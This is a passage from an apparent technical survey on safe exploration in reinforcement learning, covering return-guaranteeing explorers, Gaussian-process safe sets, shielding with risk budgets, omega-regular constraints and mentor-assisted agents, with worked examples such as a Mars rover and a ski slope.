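The first experiments used grids in which every square has a random height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares around it. The comparison algorithm, a version of the standard explorer R-MAX, goes wherever it expects to uncover the most unseen squares. On one grid, its third action left it stuck. The safe explorer looked at more of the map first. Once it could see a way back, it made a move it had earlier ruled out. On random grids of up to 40 by 40 squares,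 agents with the safety constraint explored a larger share of the map than those without it, because agents without it could get stuck and be unable to explore further.

A second test simulated a rover on a real 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could get trapped in craters. The table shows how much each rover reduced its uncertainty (measured as entropy) about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

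| Safety level δ | Reduction in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied a limit of 0.98 to the average transitions, without the penalty, did just as badly, so the problem with averages also arises in practice. At a level of 1, the rover could not explore at all. The rover that accepted the most risk learned the most, but Moldovan and Abbeel do not report how often rovers at each level became unable to return. Planning all 15,000 steps at a level of 0.98 would take about 24 hours.

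### From a random recall to an endless run

The discount factor here represents the random recall, which at the rover's $\gamma=0.999$ has a probability of 0.001 after each step. Suppose a plan is certain to take the rover into a trap after 4,000 steps unless it is recalled first. The chance that the recall comes later than that is only 1.8%, so the plan counts as safe at a level of 0.98. Replanning solves this problem, because the same plan fails the safety test once the trap is less than about 3,900 steps away.

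But replanning also renews the agent's risk allowance at every step, because each new plan treats the current state as home. If the agent used the full 2% at each of 100 steps, the probability that it could still return to its original home would be only 0.13. An endless run needs a single allowance for the whole run, measured from one home, but the guarantee covers each plan separately.

The calculation of the return policy needs no such change, because it has no discount factor and $v$ counts a return however late it comes. The case for being able to return is also stronger under the average-reward objective. A trip home takes finite time, so it doesn't affect the long-run average. An agent that can get home with certainty can therefore still achieve at least the gain it could at the start, however many experiments have failed.

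### Known movement and unknown hazards

The problem becomes much easier if the agent knows exactly where each action leads and only has to learn which places are harmful. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents an algorithm for this case, called SafeMDP. The three counterexamples don't apply here because visiting a state twice is no riskier than visiting it once, the agent knows every route back, and there are no transition probabilities to average.

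The agent still has to learn the cost $c(s)$ of each state, which must never exceed a limit $\ell$. (The original equivalently requires a safety score to stay above a threshold.) SafeMDP estimates costs with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a probability distribution over functions. The designer chooses a *kernel*, which sets how closely the costs of two states are related, usually according to the distance between them. After each measurement, the model gives every state an estimated cost and a standard deviation, which is small near measured states and grows with distance from them. The highest plausible cost, $u(s)$, is the estimate plus a multiple of the standard deviation. SafeMDP also assumes that the cost changes by at most a known amount $L$, the *Lipschitz constant*, per unit of distance.

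The agent keeps a set of states that it may visit, and adds a state only if it passes three tests:

- *Safe*: some state $s'$ in the set satisfies $u(s')+L\,d(s,s')\le\ell$, where $d$ is the distance between the two.
- *Reachable*: one action leads to the state from somewhere in the set.
- *Returnable*: a path leads from the state back to the set, and every state on the path passes the safety test.

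For example, a ski slope might be divided into cells numbered from 0 at the top. The limit is 10, costs change by at most 2 from one cell to the next, and measurements are accurate to within 1. The agent starts in cell 0 and can move one cell up or down, except that it cannot climb the ledge from cell 5 to cell 4. A lift runs from cell 6 back to cell 0.

| Cell measured | Reading | Highest plausible cost there | Cells that pass the safety test | Cells the agent may visit |
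|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 0 to 5 | 0 to 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 to 6 | 0 to 6 |

The first reading shows that cell 3 costs at most $4+3\times2=10$, which is just within the limit. After the second reading, cell 5 is safe and reachable, but the agent has to stay out because it could not climb back up the ledge and does not yet know whether cell 6, where the lift starts, is safe. The third reading shows that cell 6 is safe, so the agent may go down the ledge and take the lift home.

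SafeMDP looks for states where a favourable reading could enlarge the set, picks the most uncertain one, and takes the shortest safe path there to measure it. Turchetta and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and, after a finite number of measurements, finds every state that it could safely certify, up to a chosen accuracy. The allowed failure probability covers the whole run, so it does not grow with each new plan. The guarantee requires a safe starting area, known deterministic movement and correct assumptions about smoothness.

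SafeMDP guided a rover through a simulated Martian area of 120 by 70 metres, with a hill that the rover could not climb and a crater that it could not leave. In 525 rounds of measurement, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach. A version without the return test soon got stuck. One that kept the return test but ignored hazards crossed the edge of the crater and tried an unsafe action, because the movement model treated every square as reachable. A third version kept both tests but measured wherever it was most uncertain. It stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

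### Earning reward inside the safe area

SafeMDP maps the safe area without regard to reward. Wachi and Sui's algorithm, SNO-MDP, first enlarges the safe set in the same way, then maximises discounted reward within it, using optimistic estimates of rewards it has not yet measured. This optimism is harmless at the second stage because the agent has already ruled out the dangerous places.

Mapping the whole safe area can take a long time, so SNO-MDP has an optional rule for stopping early. The agent plans as if every state that might be safe is safe, assuming the highest plausible rewards outside the area already certified as safe and the lowest plausible rewards inside it. If the best plan still stays inside, the agent stops looking for more safe states. On Martian terrain, SNO-MDP with this rule earned 78% of the reward earned by an agent with full knowledge, compared with 49% without the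 rule and 34% for SafeMDP. A variant that weights each uncertain state by its probability of being safe earned 81%, but it has no guarantee of near-optimal reward. None of the algorithms took an unsafe action.

Early stopping is less useful in an endless run, because a finite mapping stage does not lower the long-run average reward. Early stopping can even lower that average, because the stopping rule relies on discounted reward. The Mars test used a discount factor of 0.9, which gives a reward 50 steps away only 0.5% of its full weight. An agent may therefore stop before it has certified the route to a place where it could earn more reward indefinitely.

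Both algorithms assume that each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, but a real rover can skid. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends the return test to random movement with known probabilities. The agent keeps a state only if some action there has a chance of bringing it closer to the known safe set and no chance of taking it outside the states it has kept. Removing one state can make others fail, so the agent repeats the test until it has no more states to remove. From any remaining state, the agent can return to the known safe set with probability 1, although it may need many attempts.

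This is stricter than δ-safety and forbids even a single "boost", but it suits an endless run, where any fixed risk per step eventually leads to disaster. The test depends only on which outcomes are possible, so an error in their probabilities does not affect safety unless it makes a possible outcome look impossible.

Shinde and colleagues ran 80 trials on grids with hazards, in which each move went as intended only 35% of the time and otherwise ended on a neighbouring diagonal. Their agent reached the goal in every trial without entering an unsafe state. A similar algorithm that didn't account for the randomness reached the goal in 35% of trials and broke the safety limit in the other 65%. A version of their algorithm for continuous spaces lacks the guarantee that the agent can return.

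### One-way steps worth taking

Requiring the agent to be able to return also forbids useful irreversible steps. If the home state is Crate, the state in which the machine arrives from the factory, the agent may not unpack the machine and never earns any reward. Lowering δ to 0.7 or 0.5 doesn't help, because the probability of getting back into the crate is zero. The designer can make Cool the home state instead, but has to know beforehand that unpacking is a good idea.

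The loss can be large even when the agent starts in the right place. Suppose the machine has a permanent upgrade that raises its gain from 2/3 to 1, and the agent knows exactly what the upgrade does. The rule still forbids the upgrade because the agent could never return to the old machine. After a million steps, the agent has lost about 333,000 units of reward. The same difficulty arises when reachability is used to measure side effects.

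An early workshop paper, *safe exploration*, avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can achieve its goal and then return to the start, and calls this natural for most interesting real-world problems. The assumption is reasonable for a robot that has to search an earthquake site and come out again. But landing a rover on Mars is irreversible, so a rule that the agent must be able to return would have forbidden it.

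Moldovan and Abbeel mention that their method can also put a lower bound on the expected total reward instead of the probability of return. Such a constraint would allow the upgrade. But the agent would then have to predict the reward after an irreversible step, where it has no data of its own, so its safety would depend even more on its prior.

### Where smoothness fails

An agent that estimates a cell's cost from nearby cells is in danger wherever the cost changes suddenly. Suppose cell 7 of the ski slope is a crevasse with a cost of 40. The agent measures a cost of 5 at cell 6, concludes that cell 7 costs at most $6+2=8$, and goes in. To allow for the crevasse, the Lipschitz constant would have to be at least 35 per cell. With that value, the agent can conclude from its first reading only that cell 1 costs at most 39, so it never leaves cell 0. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that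 nobody can guarantee safety without prior knowledge if the hazard is discontinuous. A camera that shows the crevasse from a distance would help more than a better statistical model.

Even when the unknown function is smooth, the safety test requires a bound on how smooth it is. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) examines the algorithms from which SafeMDP takes this test. These algorithms tune a machine by trying only settings that are probably safe. For a valid error margin, the Gaussian process needs an upper bound on the function's *norm*, which measures how sharply the function varies relative to the kernel. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe know of no way to derive such a bound from ordinary engineering knowledge. A longer paper, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), likewise finds no practically relevant case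 in which anyone has derived a numerical bound from realistic prior knowledge.

Researchers also tend to replace the proven error margin with a much smaller one. SafeMDP's theorem multiplies the standard deviation by $\sqrt{\beta_t}$, where $\beta_t$ is a scaling factor (not the belief $\beta$). For a 5% chance of failure and 100 measurements, the multiplier is more than 360 under any reasonable assumption about the terrain. The experiments set $\beta_t$ to 2, a multiplier of about 1.4. If the model is correct, the true cost of a given state exceeds the estimate by more than this smaller margin about 8% of the time. The rover's good record on Mars is therefore evidence about a less cautious algorithm than the one in the theorem. The team also had to tune the model to get both safety and useful exploration. Fiedler and colleagues found in simulations that constant margins can fail to contain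 the true function, and that a wrong bound on the norm leads to significant safety violations.

Their remedy is to base safety only on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on measurement noise. An engineer may be able to get the constant from physics or a detailed simulation. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm. It instead estimates the norm from data and deliberately errs on the high side.

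*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, September 2026) applied the Lipschitz approach to MDPs. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, keeps the return test and the two stages of SNO-MDP, but estimates each cost by a weighted average of nearby measurements. The time per update doesn't depend on the number of measurements, whereas with a Gaussian process it grows with the cube of that number. On Martian terrain, CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds of computation, compared with 10.73 for SNO-MDP, although Murali and colleagues note that it generally needs more steps. It entered no unsafe states, while SNO-MDP entered one. On the ski slope, CoLSafe-MDP would still go into the crevasse if its designer had set the Lipschitz constant to 2.

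## What can be guaranteed when only the possible transitions are known?

An engineer often knows what could happen after an action but not how likely it is. For example, a gust may push a drone into the next cell of its route map, but nobody has measured how often this happens. The agent has a graph that lists the possible next states for each state and action, but it must learn the probabilities and the rewards. The graph is enough to keep an agent out of specified unsafe states throughout an unbroken run. Adding a lower bound on the probabilities also allows guarantees about average reward.

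### Removing dangerous actions

For a rule that certain states must never occur, the agent can do all the safety work before its first step:

1. Mark the unsafe states.
2. Remove every action that could lead to a marked state.
3. Mark every state that has no action left, and repeat from step 2 until nothing changes.

This approach assumes that the worst possible next state always occurs. The following example applies it to a larger version of the machine, in which "overdrive" can make it smoke and only Broken is unsafe.

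| State | Action | Possible next states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool | Slow | Cool | Kept |
| Cool | Fast | Cool, Hot | Kept |
| Cool | Overdrive | Cool, Smoking | Removed in round 2 |
| Hot | Rest | Cool | Kept |
| Hot | Push on | Cool, Smoking | Removed in round 2 |
| Smoking | Rest | Cool, Broken | Removed in round 1 |
| Smoking | Push on | Smoking, Broken | Removed in round 1 |

The first round removes both actions in Smoking because either could break the machine. Smoking then has no actions left, so the second round removes the actions that could lead to it. The third round removes nothing, leaving the original two-state machine. UCRL2 can now explore this machine freely, and its regret bound holds relative to the best policy that never risks a breakdown.

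The method removes no more than it has to. Any policy that uses "overdrive" has some chance of making the machine smoke, after which any action may break it. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) restates this as a theorem that, when the permitted risk is zero, the method blocks every unsafe policy and no safe one.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought the method to reinforcement learning as a shield, a component that enforces the remaining choices. The shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions, or it can check the learner's choice and replace it if it is not permitted. Replacement works with almost any learning algorithm, but the learner can associate the reward with the blocked action. Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*,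 therefore advise crediting the reward to the action the agent actually took.

The graph does not have to be exact, but it must include every transition that can happen, because otherwise the agent may enter an unsafe state. If it also includes transitions that never happen, the agent may lose some reward. The graph can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the drone's destination. Pruning time grows linearly with the size of the graph, and according to Koenighofer and colleagues, current methods handle environments with billions of states.

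### The price of certainty

Suppose that running fast has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the machine. Pruning removes "fast" just as it would remove an action that always breaks the machine, and the agent earns 0.4 per step instead of about 0.67. If the owner plans to scrap the machine after 1,000 steps, pruning gives up too much reward, because the chance of a breakdown in that time without pruning is only about 0.07%. If running slow also has a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking the machine, pruning removes every action and no shield exists.

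Removing "fast" is correct in an endless run, because an agent that always runs fast breaks the machine after 1.5 million steps on average, so its long-run average reward is 0. Koenighofer and colleagues note that shields that tolerate some risk are therefore usually computed over a limited number of future steps, such as the length of a mission.

Requiring certainty sacrifices more reward when the agent would take the risk only once. Suppose that unpacking the machine from its crate carries a one-in-a-million chance of dropping and breaking it. If the agent can also wait, pruning removes the option to unpack, so the agent waits forever and earns an average reward of 0.

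### Spending a budget of risk

The shield can be relaxed to permit any action after which the agent could still keep its future risk within a limit, but this does not limit the total risk. Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the agent can use the "boost" from earlier, which breaks the machine with probability 0.1. After each successful boost, the agent could run slow forever, so the shield permits another. If the agent keeps boosting, the probability that the machine has broken by the tenth boost is about 0.65.

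Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by making the remaining risk part of the state. The agent starts with a budget $q$, the greatest permitted probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. Along with each action $a$, it chooses a new budget $q(s')$ for every possible next state, subject to

$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,q(s')\;\le\;q,\qquad q(s')\ge\beta(s').$$

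Here $\beta(s')$ is at least the lowest risk any policy can achieve from $s'$, so it is 1 for an unsafe state. If the agent chooses its action at random, the first condition applies to the average over its choices.

With a budget of 0.2, the first boost uses $0.1\times1$ and leaves $0.1/0.9$, or about 0.11, for the case where the machine survives. A second boost leaves about 0.012. That is too little to boost a third time with certainty, but the agent may boost with probability of about 0.12 and otherwise run slow. The total risk over an endless run is then exactly 0.2.

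Heck and colleagues proved that for limits strictly between 0 and 1, no ordinary shield can both guarantee safety and permit every safe policy. In their example, the agent enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room has a harmless action and a fatal one. The limit is 0.5, so a policy may take the fatal action in one room but not in both. A shield has information only about the room the agent is in, not about what the agent would have done in the other. The budget method avoids this problem because the agent must divide its budget between the rooms before one is randomly selected.

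In an endless run, a risk budget allows a limited number of risky actions, but not a risk that the agent repeats forever. A budget of 0.001 allows the agent to unpack the machine, or to take about 1,000 fast steps at a risk of one in a million each, but those fast steps do not affect the long-run average. In any finite MDP, a run that never becomes unsafe eventually uses only actions that pruning would have kept, with probability 1. The budget can therefore raise the average only by letting the agent reach a better safe region.

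The method also requires the agent to know the probabilities that matter for safety, not just the graph. With that knowledge, the shielded learner stayed within its limit throughout training in all the paper's tests, including a version of Pacman with over 100,000 states and a limit of 1%. It also collected more reward than two standard algorithms that learn to respect a cost limit. These tests used episodes and discounted reward.

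### Estimating the probabilities

An agent that knows only the graph of possible transitions has to estimate their probabilities, and a shield built on estimates can be wrong. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds the shield from an interval for each probability and assumes the worst values inside it. The intervals come from between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. With an overall confidence of 95%, these shields kept the risk within the permitted limit in the experiments. Shields that used single best estimates often exceeded the limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. With too few samples, the intervals were so wide that no shield could meet the limit.

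The samples came from a simulator. An agent would need about 3.7 million trials without an accident to show, with a 95% interval of this kind, that an action's risk is below one in a million. Learning the graph from data is also difficult, because no number of observations can rule out a sufficiently rare transition. Someone has to supply a minimum probability for any possible transition. If that minimum is 0.01, the chance of missing a given possible outcome in 459 trials is below 1%. This doesn't help with "overdrive", which the agent can't try even once without risking the machine.

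*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) starts with a known graph of possible transitions and estimates their probabilities while the agent learns. The shield is conservative at first and improves as data arrive. But a conservative shield also blocks actions just because they are unfamiliar, so the agent never collects the data that would show them to be safe. The agent therefore ignores the shield in 5% of its steps and picks at random from all actions.

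In a task of flying past checkpoints near a gravity well, this agent's final policy crashed in about 4% of episodes, compared with 99% for an agent with no shield. It earned a reward of 8.3, compared with 19.9 for an agent whose shield used the true probabilities. Another task tested risks that build up over a 100-step road. A shield that looked 75 steps ahead left 40% of episodes unsafe, and one that looked 100 steps ahead left none. An endless run has no final step to determine how far ahead the shield should look. More seriously, an agent that ignores its shield in 5% of steps eventually tries "overdrive", and without a reset it loses the machine.

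### Rules with no deadline

Some requirements can't be broken at any particular moment. For example, a robot that must return to its charger infinitely often can stay away for any finite length of time. Marking a state as unsafe or removing a single action therefore can't enforce this requirement.

*Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints* (Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin, 2018) studies how high an average reward an agent can earn under such rules in one unbroken run. The agent knows the graph and a lower bound $\pi_{\min}$ on every nonzero transition probability, and it learns the probabilities and rewards as it acts.

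Each rule assigns a number to every state, and a run obeys the rule if the smallest number that recurs forever is even. For the rule that the robot must keep returning to its charger, the charger has the number 0 and every other state has 1. The smallest recurring number is then 0 if the robot keeps returning and 1 if it stops. The same format can express pure safety rules and many others.

A rule holds *surely* if every possible run obeys it, and *almost surely* if the runs that break it have total probability zero. For example, someone who tosses a coin forever will almost surely get heads at some point, but not surely, because an endless row of tails is possible. The two senses coincide for pure safety rules, because a run breaks such a rule after finitely many steps, and any finite sequence of possible steps has positive probability.

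The theory also relies on *end components*. An end component is a set of states with a set of permitted actions for each state. These actions never lead outside the component, and the agent can use them to get from any state in it to any other. An end component is therefore like a communicating MDP inside a larger one. The agent can find all the end components from the graph alone. Once it has removed every state from which it could not keep the rule, it can explore within a single end component without getting trapped.

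### Learning with an occasional detour

One of the paper's examples has two actions with unknown success rates, which we can picture as a robot's two delivery routes. Each successful delivery earns a reward of 1. A successful delivery on route A ends at the charger, while route B never passes it. Route A succeeds with probability 0.6 and route B with probability 0.8, but the robot knows neither probability.

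The robot first tries each route $n$ times. With 877 tries each, both estimates are within 0.05 of the truth with probability at least 95%. If route B looks better, the robot can't simply use it forever, because it would never charge again. Instead, it takes route B $K$ times, then route A once, and repeats this cycle. Its average reward is

$$\frac{0.8\,K+0.6}{K+1}=0.8-\frac{0.2}{K+1},$$

which is 0.79 for $K=19$ and 0.798 for $K=99$. The robot takes route A infinitely often, so it reaches the charger infinitely often with probability 1.

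This strategy needs only finite memory, meaning a fixed number of internal states to count trips and store its decision. With unlimited memory, the robot could keep refining its estimates and lengthening the stretches on route B, and its average would reach exactly 0.8.

No strategy can satisfy this rule on every possible run, because route A could fail every time. We also can't replace the rule with a deadline and then prune, because any deadline could pass without a successful delivery on route A, so pruning would leave nothing.

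The rule also doesn't limit the number of trips between charges, as a real battery requires. With $K=19$, the robot charges once every 33 trips on average, but the gap between charges can be arbitrarily long. If the battery lasts 100 trips, the robot attempts route A five times in that period, and all five attempts fail with probability 1%. In an endless run, this eventually happens.

### Keeping the rule in every run

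Another example shows how to keep a rule surely. Route A always ends at the charger but earns little. Route B earns more but ends at the charger only with some probability, say 0.5. After learning that route B is better, the robot uses it in blocks of 10 trips, then 11, then 12 and so on. If it ever completes a block without reaching the charger, it switches to route A forever.

Every possible run obeys the rule. Either each block includes a visit to the charger, or the robot switches to the route that always leads there. The probability of ever switching is at most

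$$0.5^{10}+0.5^{11}+0.5^{12}+\dots=0.5^{9}\approx0.002,$$

so the robot keeps the better route with probability at least 99.8%.

The robot does not know the 0.5 figure, so it has to choose the length of the first block using the lower bound on probabilities, $\pi_{\min}$. If $\pi_{\min}$ is 0.01, a first block of 1,077 trips gives the same assurance. Without any lower bound, the robot could not tell how many failures are too many. TUCRL has the same difficulty with states it may never reach.

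### The two guarantees and their limits

Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin prove two main results for a single end component. The designer can make the acceptable loss $\varepsilon$ and the failure probability $\gamma$ as small as desired.

- *Finite memory:* the agent keeps the rule almost surely, and with probability at least $1-\gamma$ its average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best that any policy could earn while keeping the rule almost surely.
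- *Infinite memory:* the agent keeps the rule surely, and with probability at least $1-\gamma$ its average reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best that any policy could earn while keeping the rule surely.

The second benchmark can be lower, because fewer policies keep a rule surely.

The finite-memory agent explores at random, estimates the model and picks the best region in which it can keep the rule. Once there, it alternates forever between long stretches of following the best policy and short stretches of random exploration. Each random stretch has some chance of visiting the state the rule requires, as does each trip on route A.

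The agent can do better in a *good* end component, where the smallest number on any state is even. An agent that keeps visiting every state in such a component obeys the rule. Both delivery examples are good end components.

| Rule | End component | Finite memory | Infinite memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | Within $\varepsilon$, with probability $1-\gamma$ | Optimal, with probability 1 |
| Kept almost surely | Good | Within $\varepsilon$, with probability $1-\gamma$ | Optimal, with probability 1 |
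| Kept almost surely | Not good | Within $\varepsilon$, with probability $1-\gamma$ | No better in general |
| Kept surely | Good | — | Optimal, with probability $1-\gamma$ |
| Kept surely | Not good | — | Within $\varepsilon$, with probability $1-\gamma$ |

Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin also show by example that these guarantees cannot be strengthened in general. A finite-memory agent bases its final choice on a limited sample, and any limited sample can be misleading. The agent therefore can't guarantee with certainty that it will come within $\varepsilon$ of the best average, or guarantee exact optimality even with high probability.

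Infinite memory removes that obstacle, but requiring a rule to hold in every possible run creates another. In the second delivery example, a robot that must reach the charger in every possible run has to give up route B after some long series of failures. Such a series has a positive probability even when route B is the better choice, so the robot can't earn the best average with probability 1.

The third obstacle arises in end components that are not good. For example, a robot might work in two warehouses joined by a public road that it is allowed to use only finitely many times. It can work in either warehouse forever, but it must eventually stop crossing and stay in one. After that it learns nothing more about the other. More trips beforehand make a wrong choice less likely but can't rule it out, however much memory the robot has.

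Learning can also take a very long time. The proof guarantees a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best average reward only if each estimated probability is accurate to within $\varepsilon\,\pi_{\min}/(24S)$, where $S$ is the number of states. For the two-state machine with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.05$, this accuracy takes about three million observations of each action in each state, or roughly 95 million steps of random exploration. The bound grows exponentially with the number of states because random exploration may take exponentially long to reach some of them.

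### Which region the agent ends up in

Most graphs contain several separate end components, with one-way moves between them. Křetínský and colleagues extend both guarantees to this case, but only for the component where the run settles. The agent comes close to the best average reward available there, but a much higher average might have been possible in another component.

In the Heaven or Hell problem, the theorem still allows the agent to end up in Hell. Even if the agent knows the graph, pruning removes nothing, because each destination is an end component that breaks no rule.

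The designer can tell the agent to stay in a component with high rewards or, where a way out exists, to leave one with disappointing rewards. The graph shows which moves the agent cannot undo, but not which of them are worth making. The paper leaves open how best to choose between staying and leaving.

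## Can advice from a mentor replace prior knowledge?

A mentor can tell the agent whether an irreversible move is worth making, which a graph of possible transitions does not show. In the Heaven or Hell problem, one correct answer from the mentor lets the agent reach Heaven without having to learn where the other action leads.

If the agent asked at every step, the mentor could do the job alone. Researchers therefore count questions as well as regret, and want both to grow more slowly than the number of steps $T$. This is easy when there are few states and the mentor always acts the same way in each one. The agent can ask once per state and copy the answer from then on, so the two-state machine needs two questions. But an agent that only copies never does better than its mentor, and in most real environments exactly the same state never comes up twice.

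### Advice in a finite world

*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019) gives the agent previews instead of advice. The agent proposes a policy and receives a roll-out, a sample of what happens when someone follows that policy from the agent's current state. An agent that asks about "overdrive" sees a machine break and stay broken, while its own machine is unharmed. This method requires an accurate simulator or a spare machine that can be broken.

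In a large class of multichain MDPs, the algorithm's regret is of order $\sqrt T$, and the roll-outs contain only about $\log T$ steps in total. The algorithm also did better than UCRL and R-MAX in small grid worlds. But the bounds depend on how bad an irreversible action can be. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that in the worst case both the regret and the number of roll-outs grow linearly with time.

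In *delegative reinforcement learning*, which Kosoy introduced in the same year, the agent can hand over single steps. An advisor then acts on the real machine, and the agent observes both the action and the result. The advisor has to meet two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that lowers the best long-run average reward still attainable.
- It takes a best long-run action with probability greater than some $\varepsilon$.

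An advisor can meet both conditions and still be mediocre. For example, one who picks "slow" or "fast" by coin toss in Cool earns 0.56 per step, while the best policy earns 2/3. An agent that always delegates to this advisor would earn no more than 0.56, so to do better it has to learn which of the advisor's actions are best.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which must be true. Each describes both the transitions and the advisor's policy. The algorithm then works as follows:

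1. At the start of each block of steps, draw a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, and plan to follow its best policy.
2. Before each action, check whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking it. If so, take it. Otherwise, delegate.
3. Update the probabilities after each step, and discard any hypothesis that falls below a threshold.

Suppose the agent has two hypotheses. Under the first, which is true, "overdrive" breaks the machine and the advisor chooses between "slow" and "fast". Under the second, "fast" breaks it and the advisor chooses between "slow" and "overdrive". The agent can't run the machine fast at first, because under the second hypothesis the advisor would never do so. It delegates to the advisor, who takes two attempts on average to choose "fast". This rules out the second hypothesis, so the agent can then run the machine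 fast by itself. It never tries "overdrive", because under the true hypothesis the advisor would never choose it.

Kosoy's bounds use discounted reward, with $1/(1-\gamma)$ in place of the number of steps. When $1/(1-\gamma)$ is one million, and leaving out constants, the bounds are about 31,600 for regret and about 32 for the number of times the agent delegates. Both bounds also grow as $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. With ten hypotheses, this factor alone raises the regret bound to a million, the greatest possible loss. Listing the hypotheses also requires prior knowledge, since someone has to be sure that the true one is among them.

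### A pessimist with a mentor

Nobody can write a short list of hypotheses for a complicated environment. Cohen and colleagues, who proved that asymptotically optimal agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, also designed an agent called Mentee for the same very general setting. Mentee explores only by letting a mentor act, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. Its prior leaves it only a finite amount to learn, so the probability that it defers to the mentor tends to zero, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor would from the same position. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor's actions, but when it acts for itself it maximises expected reward, and a wrong generalisation could lead it into a trap.

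Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, addressed this by making the agent pessimistic whenever it acts alone. At each step, it does the following:

1. Keep the most probable models of the world until together they cover a fraction $\beta$ of its belief, such as 95%.
2. Find the policy whose value in the worst of these models is highest.
3. Draw one model of the world and one of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and estimate what the mentor would earn. If this exceeds the worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, let the mentor act. Otherwise, follow the pessimistic policy.

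A sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before. The proof imagines a world that behaves exactly like the real one until the event happens and pays nothing afterwards. As long as the event has not happened, no observation can count against this model, so it never becomes less probable relative to the truth. With a high enough $\beta$, the agent always keeps the model and assigns a worst-case value of zero to causing the event. It therefore does something else or asks the mentor. (The destruction theorem used the opposite model, in which an eleventh jump from a bridge brings eternal reward.)

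The probability that the agent causes the event is at most $(1-\beta)/w_E$, where $w_E$ is the prior probability of the imagined world. If $w_E$ is one in a million, keeping the risk below 5% requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999995. The designer doesn't have to describe the event or even think of it, but the mentor must be someone who wouldn't cause it. Cohen and Hutter prefer this to having a mentor watch and intervene, because a person may fail to recognise a dangerous series of actions that they would never take themselves.

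The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. A very pessimistic agent would not install a permanent upgrade unless the mentor had already done so. It can still outperform its mentor by choosing better among familiar actions. In one example, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and one that earns 0.5, and the agent learns to pick the better one more than half the time.

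Cohen and Hutter give no bound on how long learning takes, and the calculation is intractable for all but the simplest sets of models. Their reward guarantee also compares the agent only with a mentor who takes over from the agent's current position. An agent in Hell would satisfy that guarantee because the mentor could do no better from there, so only the theorem about new events protects against traps.

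### Asking when no similar state has come up

Plaut and colleagues replace the list of possible worlds with a measure of how similar two states are. They describe each state by $n$ numbers, such as temperature and speed, and assume that advice for one state is nearly as good in a similar one. They call this *local generalisation*. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding a catastrophe when taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's choice there. Then for any two states $s$ and $s'$,

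$$\big|\mu(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\;\le\;L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert.$$

Both terms concern what happens in $s$. The first is for the right advice and the second for advice borrowed from $s'$.

How large $L$ must be depends partly on how cautious the mentor is. Suppose running fast is harmless up to 60 degrees and fatal above that. If the mentor runs fast up to 60 degrees, following that advice at a fraction of a degree higher is fatal, so no finite $L$ is large enough. If the mentor switches to slow at 40 degrees, an $L$ of 0.05 per degree is enough.

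The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm that proposes an action at each step. It looks for an earlier state within distance $\varepsilon$ of the current one where it asked for help and the mentor chose the same action. If it finds one, it takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and records it. In the next example, $\varepsilon$ is 5 degrees, $L$ is 0.01 per degree, and the mentor switches from fast to slow at 57 degrees.

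| Temperature | Proposed action | Nearest recorded state with that advice | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55° | Fast | None | Asks, and the mentor chooses fast |
| 56° | Fast | 55° | Runs fast |
| 70° | Fast | 55°, too far away | Asks, and the mentor chooses slow |
| 67° | Slow | 70° | Runs slow |
| 59° | Fast | 55° | Runs fast, although the mentor would run slow |

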